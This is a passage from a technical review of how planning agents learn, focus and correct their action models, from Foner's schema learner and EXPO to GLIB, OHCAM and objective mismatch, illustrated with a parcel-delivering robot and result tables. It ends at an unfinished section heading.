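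In the parcel world, a programmer could do the same for the goal of holding the key. The percepts would be the positions of the robot and the key and whether the robot is holding the key, and the actions would be moving, picking up the key and putting it down. This excludes the lamps, as relevance analysis does. But relevance analysis uses the action models to work out what to exclude, while here the programmer has to know this in advance. If the programmer left "holding the key" off the list of percepts for unlocking the door, the robot would find that unlocking sometimes works but could never learn that this depends on holding the key.

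Foner's agent has no learning goals by Ram and Leake's definitions, because it never represents that it lacks some piece of knowledge. Its task goals limit what it can learn.

In *Related Work*, Foner uses a scheme by Markovitch and Scott (1993) to compare his program with other learners. In this scheme, a learner can be selective about which experiences it has, what it attends to in each, what it stores, what it later forgets and what it uses. Foner classifies his program as selective in what it attends to and what it uses. However, the lists of actions also make the program selective about which experiences it has, since an infant that may move only its eye never experiences moving its hand.

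### How much work a goal saves

The table compares three runs of 5,000 steps, using figures from *Goal-dependent Learning* and the preceding chapter, *Goal-independent Learning*.

| Focus | All schemas | Reliable schemas | Comparisons (millions) | Reliable schemas per million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,756 | 993 | 1,066 | 0.9 |
| Recent changes | 1,134 | 398 | 13 | 30.2 |
| Recent changes and a goal | 227 | 111 | 2.1 | 52.4 |

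In *Conclusions*, Foner reports that the two methods together improved efficiency by a factor of more than 50. Most of this came from the simpler method, attending only to recent changes, which accounts for a factor of more than 30. Adding the goal contributed a further factor of about 1.7. In another pair of runs, where the program updated its statistics for all schemas, the goal raised the number of reliable schemas per million comparisons from 10.3 to 26.1, a factor of about 2.5.

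These figures measure efficiency in computation. The order is reversed when efficiency is measured in experience, because the same 5,000 steps produced 993 reliable schemas without any focus and only 111 with both methods. Foner estimates that a robot attending only to recent changes would need about twice as many steps to learn as much as one without any focus. He considers this a minor drawback, because the robot could carry a much smaller and cheaper processor. He gives no such estimate for learning with a goal, where the table shows a larger gap. Computers have become much faster since 1994, so for a physical robot the extra steps may now matter more than the saved computation.

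However, the schemas learned with a goal were more detailed. Foner compared two longer runs in which the agent attended only to recent changes. Each run produced about 3,200 schemas, of which about 1,300 were reliable.

| | Without a goal | With a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 112 | 994 |
| Synthetic items | 13 | 119 |

A *conjunction* is a combination of several bits in a context or result, such as "holding the key and in B". A *synthetic item* is a bit that the program creates for something its senses don't show directly. Suppose looking left only sometimes brings an object into view, but once it has worked, it usually keeps working for a while. The program then adds a bit for "looking left would work now". In effect, this bit represents an object that is still there when the infant looks away.

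The extra detail comes partly from practice. An infant that chooses at random among ten actions makes any particular eye movement in 10 per cent of steps. When it may normally move only its eye, the figure rises to over 20 per cent. The program also has fewer bits to predict, so it moves on sooner from simple schemas to more specific ones. Longer runs can also produce this detail without a goal. Foner notes that when Drescher ran the original program for much longer on parallel computers, it also formed large numbers of conjunctions and synthetic items.

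### Making plans from schemas

To test whether the agent had learned anything useful, Foner switched off learning and had the agent plan by chaining its schemas. The context of the first schema had to match the current situation, and the result of each schema had to include the whole context of the next.

This rule is stricter than in a STRIPS planner, which assumes facts stay the same unless an action changes them. In the parcel world, a schema for moving from A to B could not lead to one for unlocking the door, because its result does not include having the key. The robot would need a schema in which it moves to B with the key and still has the key when it arrives. Conjunctions are therefore important for planning. Drescher's program looks for a conjunction in the results of actions only if some highly reliable schema already has it as a context.

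Foner's planner often had 30,000 chains of schemas to choose from, and most of them were bad. Some went left, right and left again, while others relied on schemas that almost never worked. Foner tried four ways of scoring a schema from its reliability (R), the number of bits it mentions (I) and the total number of bits (N). A chain's score is the product of its schemas' scores.

The following example uses three plans to show the differences. The good plan has two steps, each with a reliability of 0.9. The padded plan adds two equally reliable steps that cancel each other out. The hopeless plan has one step with a reliability of 0.01. Each schema includes two of the 100 bits.

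| Score of a schema | Good plan | Padded plan | Hopeless plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.01 | Good |
| R × I | 3.24 | 10.5 | 0.02 | Padded |
| R × I / 2N | 0.000081 | 0.0000000066 | 0.0001 | Hopeless |
| R^I | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.0001 | Good |

When the planner used reliability alone, it chose very short plans made of reliable schemas that did little to reach the goal. To favour schemas that predict more, Foner multiplied reliability by the number of bits. Most schemas then scored above one, and every extra step improved a plan. Dividing by the number of bits overcorrected, because each step now lowered a plan's score so much that the planner always chose the shortest plan. In one case it chose to move the eye left regardless of where the object was, although this had practically no chance of success.

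Foner's final choice was R^I, which he says gives scores close to one to fairly reliable schemas that mention several bits, and very low scores to unreliable ones. He is right about unreliable schemas, but the formula also penalises detail. A schema with a reliability of 0.9 scores 0.81 if it mentions two bits and only 0.66 if it mentions four. If all schemas mention the same number of bits, R^I ranks plans in the same order as R. It is therefore unclear why R^I should solve the problem with using reliability alone. Some of the failures in Foner's tests may be due to poor choice of plan rather than lack of knowledge.

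### Did learning with a goal improve the plans?

The main test was again to centre an object in the infant's vision. Foner hid some of the agent's schemas from the planner to simulate earlier stages of learning. The figures below are for plans made once and then carried out, and they exclude attempts where the object was already centred.

| Schemas available | Attempts | Successes as planned |
|---|---|---|
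| 336 | 52 | 19 |
| 1,010 | 50 | 20 |
| 2,020 | 50 | 40 |
| 3,367 | 50 | 46 |

With all its schemas, the agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time, and its successful plans were far shorter than the 13.4 steps that random actions took on average. It had clearly learned how moving its eye affects what it sees.

An agent that had learned without a goal did even better on this task, which Foner had not expected, because it had spent part of its effort on other things. His explanation is that about half of the infant's bits describe fine details in the central region. There are only a few objects, and all the details of an object move together when the eye moves. If the agent hasn't learned how a movement shifts the coarse image, it can usually find a schema about some detail to use instead.

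The goal may still help at a very early stage. When replanning after every action, an agent with 336 schemas learned with a goal succeeded in 27 of 50 attempts, while an agent with 370 schemas learned without a goal succeeded in 13. But luck probably played a large part in both results.

Foner then chose a target near the lower left corner of the infant's view, where there are no fine details. The agent that had learned without a goal failed in all 50 attempts. None of its 3,600 schemas had an object at that position as its result, so it couldn't make a plan. The agent that had learned with the goal of centring objects succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts, and in 39 of the 50 it began its plan with a schema that didn't depend on the situation. Foner presents this as evidence that goals lead to better performance. The comparison shows that broad learning can leave gaps, but a success rate of 14 per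 cent at a single position is weak evidence that learning with a goal works better.

The two agents in this test had a similar number of schemas but had used different amounts of computation and experience. The agent without a goal used Drescher's original program, which needs far more computation for each schema. With equal computation, the agent with a goal would have had a much larger advantage, but with equal experience it would probably have had fewer schemas than the other agent. So whether a goal improves learning depends partly on whether computation or experience is scarce.

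### Beliefs about things that never vary

Restricting an agent's actions can also teach it things that are false. Suppose the parcel robot can lock the door as well as unlock it, but neither action is on its list, and the door stays unlocked throughout training. The robot learns that moving from B always takes it to C. It can't discover that the door matters because it has never tried the move with the door locked, so its plan will fail the first time someone locks it.

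Foner's infant could make the same kind of mistake. If it never moved its hand, it would learn that the hand is always in the same place, and plans based on this would go wrong as soon as the hand moved. Foner therefore let it choose from all its actions 10 per cent of the time. This slowed learning, reducing the number of reliable schemas from 229 to 178 in a pair of otherwise identical runs.

The remedy can be slow when a discovery requires several particular actions. Since the infant has ten actions, it makes any particular hand movement about once in a hundred steps. If a discovery required two particular hand movements in a row, the chance of making both would be about one in 10,000 at any step. The parcel robot would have to be in B with the key before it could lock the door, so it might not find out for a very long time. The free choice also applies only to actions and leaves the list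 of percepts unchanged, so the infant may see its hand move but will not register feedback from the hand itself.

In *Conclusions*, Foner says that focus of attention did not impair the correctness or completeness of what his systems learned. His evidence supports this better for the rule about recent changes than for goals. He believed that the rule could produce false schemas only if it systematically excluded contrary evidence, and spot checks found no sign of this. But a strict list of permitted actions can exclude such evidence, which is why he added the free actions. Goals can also make learning less complete, since an agent that never attends to its hand will learn little about grasping. Foner's claim makes sense only if we judge the agent solely on the topics it was meant to learn.

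Ram and Leake accept that a completely goal-driven reasoner would notice only what it was already looking for. They assume some learning happens automatically, whatever the current goal is. Foner's focus mechanism is all or nothing, and he suggests that widening the focus from time to time might help the agent discover things by chance.

### Who decides what is relevant?

The larger difficulty is that a person had to write the lists. Foner thinks his system is unlikely to work well with many goals, partly because a programmer must specify every goal and how it relates to the others. He would have preferred a program that learns what to attend to for each goal.

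His experiments also don't show how much other learners would gain from focusing. Drescher's program, as Foner used it, cannot generalise from one position to another, so it has to learn separately for each square of its view that moving the eye right makes an object appear further left. A learner that could generalise would need far fewer schemas, so focusing might save it less work. Foner obtained similar savings in a second simulated world, where a puppet shares a room with hamsters and predators, but he ran fewer experiments there. The puppet's senses and actions were also much like the infant's, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work for a very different agent.

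*Related Work* describes an earlier method, by Kaelbling and Chapman (1990), for finding the relevant inputs from data. The agent begins with a coarse division of the world and splits it more finely where statistics suggest that a difference matters. In the parcel world, such an agent could start by ignoring the key and the lamps. Once it noticed that unlocking worked only in some situations, it could begin to distinguish situations with and without the key, even if nobody had told it that the key was important.

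Statistical tests can also mislead a learner that has little data. Foner describes a program by Hunter (1994) that looked for the causes of death in an inherited bone disease. It had about 243 features to consider but data from only about 70 genetic sequences. A program of this kind can use statistical tests to discard irrelevant features before it looks for rules, and Hunter's found new information about the disease. But if a test wrongly accepts one irrelevant feature in twenty, about twelve out of 243 will pass by chance. A robot can reduce this problem by taking further actions to check which features matter.

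## How can plans and failed plans show an agent what to learn next?

An agent can use action models to work back from its goal and find out which facts and actions matter, but it needs to know what matters before it can learn those models efficiently. Foner avoided this circular dependency by having a programmer list what was relevant to each goal.

The agent can also break the circle itself by planning with an incomplete model. It makes the best plan it can, carries it out and compares the result of each action with its prediction. If the parcel robot tries to unlock the door and nothing happens, it needs to find out what else unlocking requires. It has no reason yet to study the effects of putting down the key or switching a lamp.

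### Learning from plans that work

Researchers first studied what a planner could learn from its successes. In 1972, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described how STRIPS could store a successful plan in a general form and reuse it as a single action, called a *macro-operator*. If the parcel robot stored "pick up the key, move to B, unlock the door" as a macro-operator, its plan to fetch the parcel would have six steps instead of eight.

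But every macro-operator also gives the planner another option to consider. With ten lamps, twelve actions are available at the start. If about twelve macro-operators were also available at each step, the robot would have about 24 options per step instead of 12. For a six-step goal that the macro-operators didn't help with, there would be about 2^6 = 64 times as many sequences to try.

*Explanation-based learning* stores a rule instead of a whole plan. The learner uses its action models to explain why a single example plan worked or failed, and keeps only the facts the explanation depends on. Suppose the goal is to have the parcel in A and the key in C, and the planner first finds the wasteful eleven-action plan. The robot has to walk back to C only because it left with the key still in its hand. The planner can therefore learn to have the robot put the key down before it leaves. Lamp 4 may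 have been on at the time, but the rule doesn't include it because the explanation doesn't involve lamps. A statistical learner would need more examples to rule out lamp 4.

PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University, learned rules of this kind for guiding its search. Minton and Carbonell, in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, describe how it learned from solutions, failures and goals that interfere with each other. But the rules were not always worth having. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the condition that a rule has to meet, which became known as the *utility problem*. Over time, the benefits of using the rule must be greater than the cost of checking whether it applies. If the planner checks the rule at every decision, this means that

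time saved per use × proportion of decisions where the rule applies > time per check

Suppose a rule takes one millisecond to check and saves 100 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies to one decision in 50, it saves two milliseconds per decision on average and is worth keeping. If it applies to one in 200, it saves only half a millisecond, which is less than the check takes. A thousand rules like that would slow the planner down by half a second per decision, even though every one of them is correct.

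*Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) reports that rules learned this way may not be useful in practice. Unlike most earlier systems, Minton's version of PRODIGY therefore estimated the benefits and drawbacks of what it learned. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni later argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same piece of reasoning as an explanation about a tall stack of blocks might. His theory also predicted that STATIC, a program that analyses a domain's description in advance, could match PRODIGY's results in some cases. This suggests that experience was not always necessary, because the action models already contained the information.

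Explanation-based learning can therefore make a planner faster, but it can't add any knowledge about the world that doesn't already follow from the planner's models. If the model of unlocking leaves out the key, every explanation of how the robot got through the door will leave it out too. To correct the model, the agent has to notice when the world doesn't behave as predicted.

### Experimenting after a failed prediction

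*Learning by Experimentation* (Gil, 1994) describes EXPO, a program that repairs PRODIGY's action models while carrying out tasks. In one example, a robot's model of opening a door leaves out the condition that the door must be unlocked. The mistake has no consequences as long as the robot encounters only unlocked doors. At a locked door, the model predicts that the door will open, but the robot finds it still closed.

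How an agent discovers a gap in its models depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | What happens | When the agent can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition | The action sometimes fails | Right after the action |
| A side effect | The agent has a false belief about the state | When it next checks that fact |
| An effect needed to reach the goal, or a whole action | The planner finds no plan | Before it acts |

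A side effect missing from the model can even leave the robot with less to do than it planned. Suppose the robot has to put down a key and get it next to a box. If the model doesn't include the fact that putting the key down also leaves it next to the box, the robot plans to push the key there afterwards. When it notices that the key is already in place, it can skip the push.

EXPO doesn't monitor everything, which Gil considers impractical. It checks an action's known preconditions beforehand and its known effects afterwards. If an action doesn't have its predicted effect, EXPO first assumes that a precondition is missing and does the following:

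1. It recalls earlier occasions on which the action worked.
2. It lists the facts that were true then but are not true now.
3. It puts the likeliest candidates first.
4. It tests them one at a time, by planning how to make the fact true and then trying the action again.
5. When the action works, it adds the fact to the preconditions.

The third step matters because the list can be long. *Efficient Domain-Independent Experimentation* (Gil, 1993) found that a failure in a domain about machining metal parts typically left 50 to 100 candidates. For instance, if the model of grinding omits the machine's need for cutting fluid, the candidates include the material of another part in the workshop. EXPO favours facts that were true every time the action worked, facts about the objects involved in the action, and facts that similar actions require. It tries the remaining candidates later instead of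 discarding them.

Gil tested these rules in a simulated robot domain after removing a fifth of the preconditions at random. To find the causes of the first ten failures, the robot had to set up 17 extra facts with all three rules and 332 without any. With half the preconditions removed, the totals for 17 failures were 89 and 728. Splitting the list in half each time took few experiments, but the robot had to set up many facts at once for each one, 1,217 in total.

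EXPO's models usually remained incomplete, but this often did not matter. With a fifth of the preconditions missing, EXPO could carry out its plans for all the test problems after practising on 40 others. With half missing, very few of its plans worked in one case, because the practice problems had not revealed a condition that many of the test problems depended on. Once EXPO had learned that condition, all the plans worked. So learning from failures gives an agent the knowledge its past tasks required, which may not be enough for new ones.

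### A lock that depends on a lamp

The parcel world can illustrate how much a failed plan narrows the search. Suppose the door has an electric lock on the same circuit as lamp 7, so the robot can unlock it only when that lamp is on. The model of unlocking doesn't include this condition. Every morning, someone returns the parcel to C and the key to A, then locks the door. The lamps stay as people left them.

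| Day | Lamps on | Result of unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3, 5 and 7 | The door unlocks |
| Tuesday | 2 and 7 | The door unlocks |
| Wednesday | None | Nothing happens |

On Wednesday, the robot picks up the key and moves to B as predicted, but the third step of the plan fails. With 37 actions and 22 facts, there are 814 pairs of an action and a fact that might affect it. The failure narrows the investigation to one action and at most 22 facts.

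The robot can use its records to narrow this down further. It is in B with the key and the parcel is in C, just as on the other days, so none of these facts can explain the failure. Lamp 7 is the only lamp that was on both times the door unlocked and is off now. The robot switches it on, tries again and succeeds. It can then add lamp 7 being on to the preconditions of unlocking. Relevance analysis will then keep lamp 7 and its two switching actions, and ignore the other nine lamps.

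This works only if the robot has recorded the lamps. With the original model, relevance analysis drops all ten. If the robot used that analysis to decide what to record, its records for the three days would be identical, and unlocking would seem to work two times out of three for no reason. The robot might keep trying on Wednesday, but it would fail every time.

Relevance analysis is therefore safer for deciding what to plan with than for deciding what to remember. EXPO records the whole state whenever it carries out an action. If storing everything takes too much memory, the robot could at least treat different results in apparently identical states as a sign that it is ignoring something. It could then start recording the lamps, although it would need more successes and failures to compare.

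Learning only from successes would cause a different problem. When every state is visible, the usual method is to take the facts common to all states before an action as its preconditions (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018, *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning*). The robot would correctly include lamp 7, but it would also include the parcel being in C, because the parcel was there on both mornings. Until it saw the door unlock with the parcel somewhere else, it would believe that the parcel had to be in C.

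Aineto and colleagues developed a method for the harder case in which the learner sees only how each example starts and ends. It treats learning as a planning problem. Each action's model starts with all possible preconditions and no effects. The planner can remove preconditions and add effects, then apply the edited models to the examples. It reaches its goal when the models can lead from the start of every example to its end.

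### Experiments that go wrong

Switching on a lamp is an experiment that uses few resources and that the robot can easily undo, but not all experiments are like this. Gil (1996), in *Planning Experiments*, points out that a plan for one task can use up resources or change the world in ways that prevent the agent from completing its other tasks.

Safra and Tennenholtz's *On Planning while Learning* studies when an agent can be sure of reaching its goal without knowing exactly how its environment works. The agent has a list of ways the environment might behave, and needs a plan that succeeds in all of them. It can succeed if, for example, one action reveals which possibility is true and another action undoes the first.

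Suppose the robot knows that the lock depends on one of the ten lamps but has no records showing which one. When it is in B with the key, it can switch on the lamps one by one and try the lock after each. This is certain to work within 20 actions if extra lamps do no harm. If a failed attempt could jam the lock, success would not be guaranteed.

Finding a plan that is guaranteed to work is PSPACE-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as classical planning. Safra and Tennenholtz show that a computer can quickly check a proposed plan when there are few enough states and possible behaviours to list, but finding one still appears to be intractable even then. An agent that experiments will often have to accept some risk.

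### Learning an action that is missing

EXPO finds missing preconditions by examining an action that failed, so this method can't be used when the planner finds no plan to execute. In *Learning New Planning Operators by Exploration and Experimentation*, Gil extended her approach to learning entirely new actions, partly by analogy with known ones. Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) instead used reinforcement learning in *SPOTTER* to learn the missing actions.

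In one of their puzzles, an agent in a grid has to open a locked door with a ball in front of it. The planner has actions such as going to an object, picking it up and using a key, but no combination of them gets the ball out of the way. The agent can also make smaller movements, such as stepping forward or turning, which the planner knows nothing about. SPOTTER uses them as follows:

1. The planner looks for a plan and finds none.
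2. The agent explores with small movements, mostly at random at first. After each movement, the planner checks whether it can now find a plan.
3. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball aside. The planner then finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
4. SPOTTER works back through this plan to find which facts must be true for it to succeed. They include having free hands and a door that isn't blocked.
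5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to bring about these facts, with a reward of one whenever they are all true.
6. Once the policy succeeds reliably enough under certain conditions, SPOTTER adds it to the planner's models as a new action, with those conditions as its preconditions.

The fourth step uses the same idea as relevance analysis. The agent's models are good enough for it to work back from the goal to the unblocked door, so it only has to learn how to reach that point.

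Over ten runs, SPOTTER learned much faster than three versions of ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. It learned to move the ball within the 20,000 episodes allowed for that puzzle. In the next puzzle, where it had to reach a square in the far room, it used the new action without further learning. The other methods needed 800,000 to a million episodes before their performance levelled off.

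Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that model-free learning eventually does better on any one task, since going through sub-goals can take longer than necessary. The new action also depends on the exact layout and would fail if the door moved one square.

The new action's preconditions can also include irrelevant facts. In a longer run, SPOTTER kept searching for better preconditions instead of adding the first acceptable version to its models. It found 9,049 versions of one action, and later versions with fewer preconditions replaced almost all the earlier ones. The longer search therefore gave the planner an action it could use in more situations.

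### Practising on unfamiliar goals

An agent can also look for gaps in its models before it has a task. Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021), in *GLIB*, had agents set themselves goals that they had never reached, and called this "goal-literal babbling". A literal is a statement that a single fact is true or false. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It picks a new goal at random, consisting of one or two facts that have never been true together in any state it has seen. It also picks an action to try once it reaches the goal.
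2. It rejects the goal if, according to its current model, the facts never change or cannot be true together.
3. It looks for a plan, using its current model. If there is none, it picks another goal. After 100 failed attempts, it takes a random action instead.
4. It carries out the plan and then tries the chosen action.
5. After each action, it records the result and corrects its model if necessary.

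Chitnis and colleagues give an example from Keys and Doors, a test domain in which an agent moves between rooms and picks up keys that unlock some of them. The agent's first model predicts that actions have no effects, so the agent can't plan for anything and moves at random. After one successful move, it concludes that it can go anywhere. Later it picks a goal that requires entering a locked room, tries to walk in and fails. It then learns that it can enter only unlocked rooms.

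This example shows why planning with a wrong model can be useful. If the model is too optimistic, the agent makes a plan that fails and learns from the failure. A model that is too pessimistic causes more trouble, because the agent finds no plan and so never tests its belief. The random actions in the third step give it a chance to discover that the belief is wrong.

Chitnis and colleagues tested GLIB in six domains, with ten runs for most results, and compared it with random actions and four earlier methods. The agents then had to solve problems whose goals contained at least three facts, so none of these goals could have come up during practice. In every domain, some version of GLIB did best. In Keys and Doors, it needed up to a hundred times less experience than the other methods. This makes sense because the agent has to fetch the right key before it can explore the next room, and random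 actions rarely achieve that.

One of the earlier methods was EXPO, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well EXPO works when used as Gil intended. EXPO learns while pursuing tasks, and it had none during practice, so the agent acted at random until it discovered an error.

Chitnis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, GLIB's model eventually becomes correct. Their proof shows that the agent sooner or later runs out of new goals and then acts at random forever. The theorem therefore shows that GLIB does no lasting harm, but only the experiments provide evidence that it learns faster than random exploration.

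How specific the goals are also matters. If the parcel robot uses general goals, such as "some lamp is on", it will stop pursuing that goal after switching on a single lamp. This saves time if the lamps are irrelevant. But if the lock depends on lamp 7, the robot may try the lock with a different lamp on and not test it again with others. With specific goals, each lamp is a new goal, and the robot may spend much of its time on lamps that affect nothing else. General goals worked better in five of the six domains. The exception was a domain with so few types of fact that the agent quickly ran out of new general goals.

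### Choosing more informative experiments

Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, found that GLIB did much worse as problems became more complex. They tested it in Baking-Large, where an agent bakes cakes and soufflés. This environment has up to 2,523 possible actions and about 1,600 facts, and baking two soufflés can take more than 26 preparatory actions. Random actions almost never achieve anything useful, and most new goals teach the agent little.

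According to Feng and colleagues, a learner needs two kinds of experience: examples of everything its actions can do, and counterexamples to its beliefs about when they work. They tested how much it would help to provide both. An *oracle*, a program with access to the correct model, first demonstrated each important effect. It then chose experiments according to what was wrong with the learned preconditions:

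- If the preconditions are too weak, the agent should try the action when they are satisfied but a missing condition is not. The parcel robot did this by accident when it tried to unlock the door with lamp 7 off.
- If they are too strong, the agent should try the action when an unnecessary condition is false. A robot that thinks the parcel has to be in C should try unlocking the door when the parcel is somewhere else.
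- If they are too weak in one way and too strong in another, either experiment will help.

In Gripper, a simple domain in which a robot carries balls, three demonstrations were enough to learn the complete model. The other domains also required experiments. In Baking-Large, the agent needed both the demonstrations and the chosen experiments to learn models that worked for new problems. An oracle that searched two steps ahead for wrong predictions usually found none and fell back on random actions.

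These results show how valuable good guidance would be, but not how to get it. An agent with access to the correct model would not need to learn one. Feng and colleagues suggest that people or language models could provide the demonstrations and help choose goals, but they leave this to future work.

An agent can do without an oracle if it compares several possible models and looks for an experiment on which they disagree. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, describe a program called OHCAM that works in this way. It can also learn effects that depend on the circumstances. In one of their examples, wiping a plate with a sponge cleans it, but only if the sponge is clean. OHCAM gives each possible condition C a score:

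score = (number of facts in C) × log α + (number of wrong predictions) × log ε

Both α and ε are between 0 and 1, so extra facts and wrong predictions lower the score. Here are some scores for the three days in the lamp example, using natural logarithms with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Extra condition for unlocking | Facts | Wrong predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −2.3 |
| Lamp 3 is on | 1 | 1 | −3.0 |
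| Lamp 7 is on | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Lamps 3 and 7 are on | 2 | 1 | −3.7 |

A wrong prediction makes a condition less likely but doesn't rule it out, so one faulty observation doesn't have to mislead the robot permanently. OHCAM starts with simple conditions and considers longer ones only if they could score better. It then simulates several courses of action and starts the one likely to reveal the most about which conditions are right. For instance, to find out whether the lock depends on lamp 3 or lamp 7, it could try the lock with only one of them on.

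After 100 actions in each of six domains, OHCAM's models could solve at least 96 per cent of the test problems in five domains and 70 per cent in the sixth. Jewett and colleagues also tested OHCAM on a real robot arm, where about 5 per cent of the information was wrong. After 250 actions, the robot solved all the test problems in two tasks, compared with 20 and 40 per cent when it used models without conditional effects. The comparison did not include GLIB or Baking-Large, so it is unclear how OHCAM would do with thousands of possible actions.

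OHCAM also considers only facts about the objects an action names when it looks for what determines the action's effect. If unlocking names only the door and the key, OHCAM can't learn that lamp 7 matters unless someone adds the lamp to the action's description. EXPO could discover that the lamp matters, because it eventually tries every recorded difference, but it would need many more experiments if the list of differences were long. Neither program could find the cause if the lock depended on a fuse in the cellar and none of the robot's 22 facts described the fuse.

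## What can a learned model leave out?

A robot whose facts don't include the fuse in the cellar will fail whenever the fuse blows. But no model can include everything, and much of what a model leaves out does no harm. Suppose two robots have each learned an imperfect model of the parcel world with its ten lamps:

- The first robot's model is correct except that it predicts no effect from unlocking the door.
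- The second robot's model is correct about the robot, the key, the parcel and the door, but it predicts that the lamps never change.

We could test the models by letting each robot act at random and counting how often its model wrongly predicts the next state. The first model is wrong at most once, however long the test lasts, because the robot can't lock the door again after unlocking it. The second model is wrong at least two-thirds of the time on average, because ten lamp switches are always available and there are never more than five other actions. But only the second robot can find a plan for fetching the parcel, and it can always find a shortest one.

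### Why accurate models can plan badly

A model-based learner usually solves two problems separately. It trains its model to give the highest possible probability to the transitions it has seen, then uses the model to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward:

training: maximise Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

control: maximise the expected value of Σ r(s, a)

The reward doesn't appear in the first line, so training treats a mistake about a lamp the same as a mistake about the door. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it in two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. Models that predicted expert runs well tended to earn more reward, but accuracy and reward showed no clear relationship when the test data covered the whole range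 of possible states.

They also deliberately altered a good model, with which the cart had earned a reward of 176. When they adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, the reward fell to 98 while the accuracy score rose slightly. A good accuracy score therefore can't rule out a bad model, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because they searched for it.

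Small errors also add up over a long plan, because the model predicts each step from its own prediction of the previous one. If each prediction independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the model has a 66 per cent chance of predicting every step of an eight-step plan correctly, and an 8 per cent chance for a fifty-step plan.

An agent that plans may also seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, as *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out. If the parcel robot's model wrongly predicted that switching on lamp 3 unlocks the door, the robot would find a plan with seven actions instead of eight and choose it every time. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward.

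Accuracy still matters, because a perfect model would serve for any goal. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learning from single steps is optimal in theory from a Bayesian point of view. The difficulty arises because real models have limited capacity and data.

The problem persists in recent neural models. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) followed models through training on a task of pushing a block into position. Their one-step predictions kept improving, but in situations that were rare in the training data, planning success peaked early at 9.2 percentage points above its starting level and ended 7.5 points above it. That drop is too small to show that further training did harm, but the extra accuracy brought no clear benefit. The models did both predict and plan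 worse where training data were sparse, so accuracy and success went together in that comparison.

*World-in-World* (2025) tested how well video models help agents complete tasks. It found that success depended more on whether the predicted video followed the agent's actions than on how realistic it looked. Further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

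### Keeping only the effects that a plan needs

Robots that plan with facts and action models have a version of the same problem, because one action can change many facts at once. In *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that has to put away books lying around a living room. When it moves towards one book, other books and some board games may come within reach too, depending on where everything lies. A learner that tries to predict all these changes ends up with complicated action models that fit only the arrangements it has seen.

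Their robot uses *bilevel planning*. A classical planner makes an outline from facts such as "the robot is holding the book". A second program then fills in details such as the exact grip and tests them in a simulator. If it finds none that work, the planner makes another outline. The outline only has to guide the search for these details, so it doesn't need to include every board game within reach.

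The learner receives demonstrations and looks for a set of action models Ω that minimises

J(Ω) = (1 − coverage) + λ × complexity

Coverage measures how much of the demonstrations the planner can reproduce, and complexity is the number of action models. Kumar and colleagues set λ, the weight on complexity, so small that the learner never reduces coverage to get fewer action models.

To decide which effects to include, the learner works back through each demonstration. At the end, the necessary facts N are those in the goal. Before each action a, they are

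N before a = pre(a) ∪ (N after a \ add(a))

These are the action's preconditions plus any later requirements that the action does not achieve. Here are some results for the eight-action parcel plan.

| Moment | Necessary facts |
|---|---|
| After the last action | at(parcel, A) |
| Before putting down the parcel | robot-at(A), holding(parcel) |
| Before the final move to A | robot-at(B), holding(parcel) |
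| Before moving into C | robot-at(B), unlocked, at(parcel, C) |
| Before unlocking the door | robot-at(B), holding(key), at(parcel, C) |

No lamp appears, even if the lamps had motion sensors and a different mixture came on at every move. Relevance analysis works back from the goal in a similar way, but it needs finished action models. Kumar and colleagues' program builds them as it goes:

1. It starts with no action models.
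2. It picks a demonstration that it can't yet reproduce and works back from the goal to the first step that no model covers.
3. It adds a model for that step. The facts that this model makes true are the necessary ones that became true in the demonstration.
4. It takes as preconditions the facts that held every time the action had this result.
5. It also tries deleting models, and leaves one out if the score improves.

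The models can also drop earlier predictions. After the robot moves to a book, the model deletes "within reach" for everything else, although some things may still be within reach. A missing fact here means only that the planner can't rely on it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in ten simulated domains, with ten runs in each. The table compares it with the best of four versions of earlier methods that learn action models by trying to predict every change.

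| Domain | Necessary changes only | Best method that predicts all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 99% | 99% |
| Cluttered Painting | 99% | 0% |
| Satellites | 93% | 95% |
| Cluttered Satellites | 95% | 6% |
| Collecting Cans | 77% | 1% |
| Sorting Books | 69% | 0% |

The cluttered domains are the most informative. Cluttered Painting differs from Painting only in that the robot can be next to many objects at a time. Leaving out irrelevant facts made no difference in Painting, where few of them change, but determined the result in Cluttered Painting. In two other domains, a neural network that imitated the demonstrations did nearly as well as the new method, so action models are not always necessary.

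### Inventing the facts

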